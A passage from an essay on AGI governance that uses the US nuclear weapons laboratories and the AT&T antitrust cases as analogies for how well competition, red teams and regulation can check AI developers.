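But the record supports Hadshar and Davidson's point that officials can weaken checks that depend on policy. The program replaced the intensive double assessment of the W76 with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. The laboratories had not held a full warhead design competition since 1992. Some observers worried that the laboratories were becoming less independent of each other as staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share computer programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* describes a 2005 task force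 that complained of "excessive competition" between the laboratories, high costs and redundant facilities. An administration could use the same complaints to justify merging two AGI laboratories.

The reviews also mostly answer technical questions for people inside the program. The red teams report to the laboratory's director, not to the public. And rivals can agree about policy. In 1978 the directors of both laboratories urged President Carter not to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have restricted their work. Two AGI laboratories might likewise be excellent at finding faults in each other's models and still agree that neither should slow down.

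### Breaking up a private monopoly

AT&T, which once provided most of the country's telephone service, is a useful test of how well regulation can restrain a single private developer. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the company from its equipment manufacturer. AT&T was important to the military, and that same year it agreed to manage Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. The Defense Department opposed a breakup, and a 1956 settlement let AT&T keep the manufacturer.

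The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, after complaints from MCI and other competitors. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the government to drop the case in 1981, but the Justice Department persisted, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. The government could still discipline a monopoly it relied on because it did not own the company and because rivals had supplied some of the evidence. The breakup came 35 years after the first lawsuit, and in that time AT&T never came close to being stronger than the government. A court might not have that much time to restrain a lab whose models were improving every few months.
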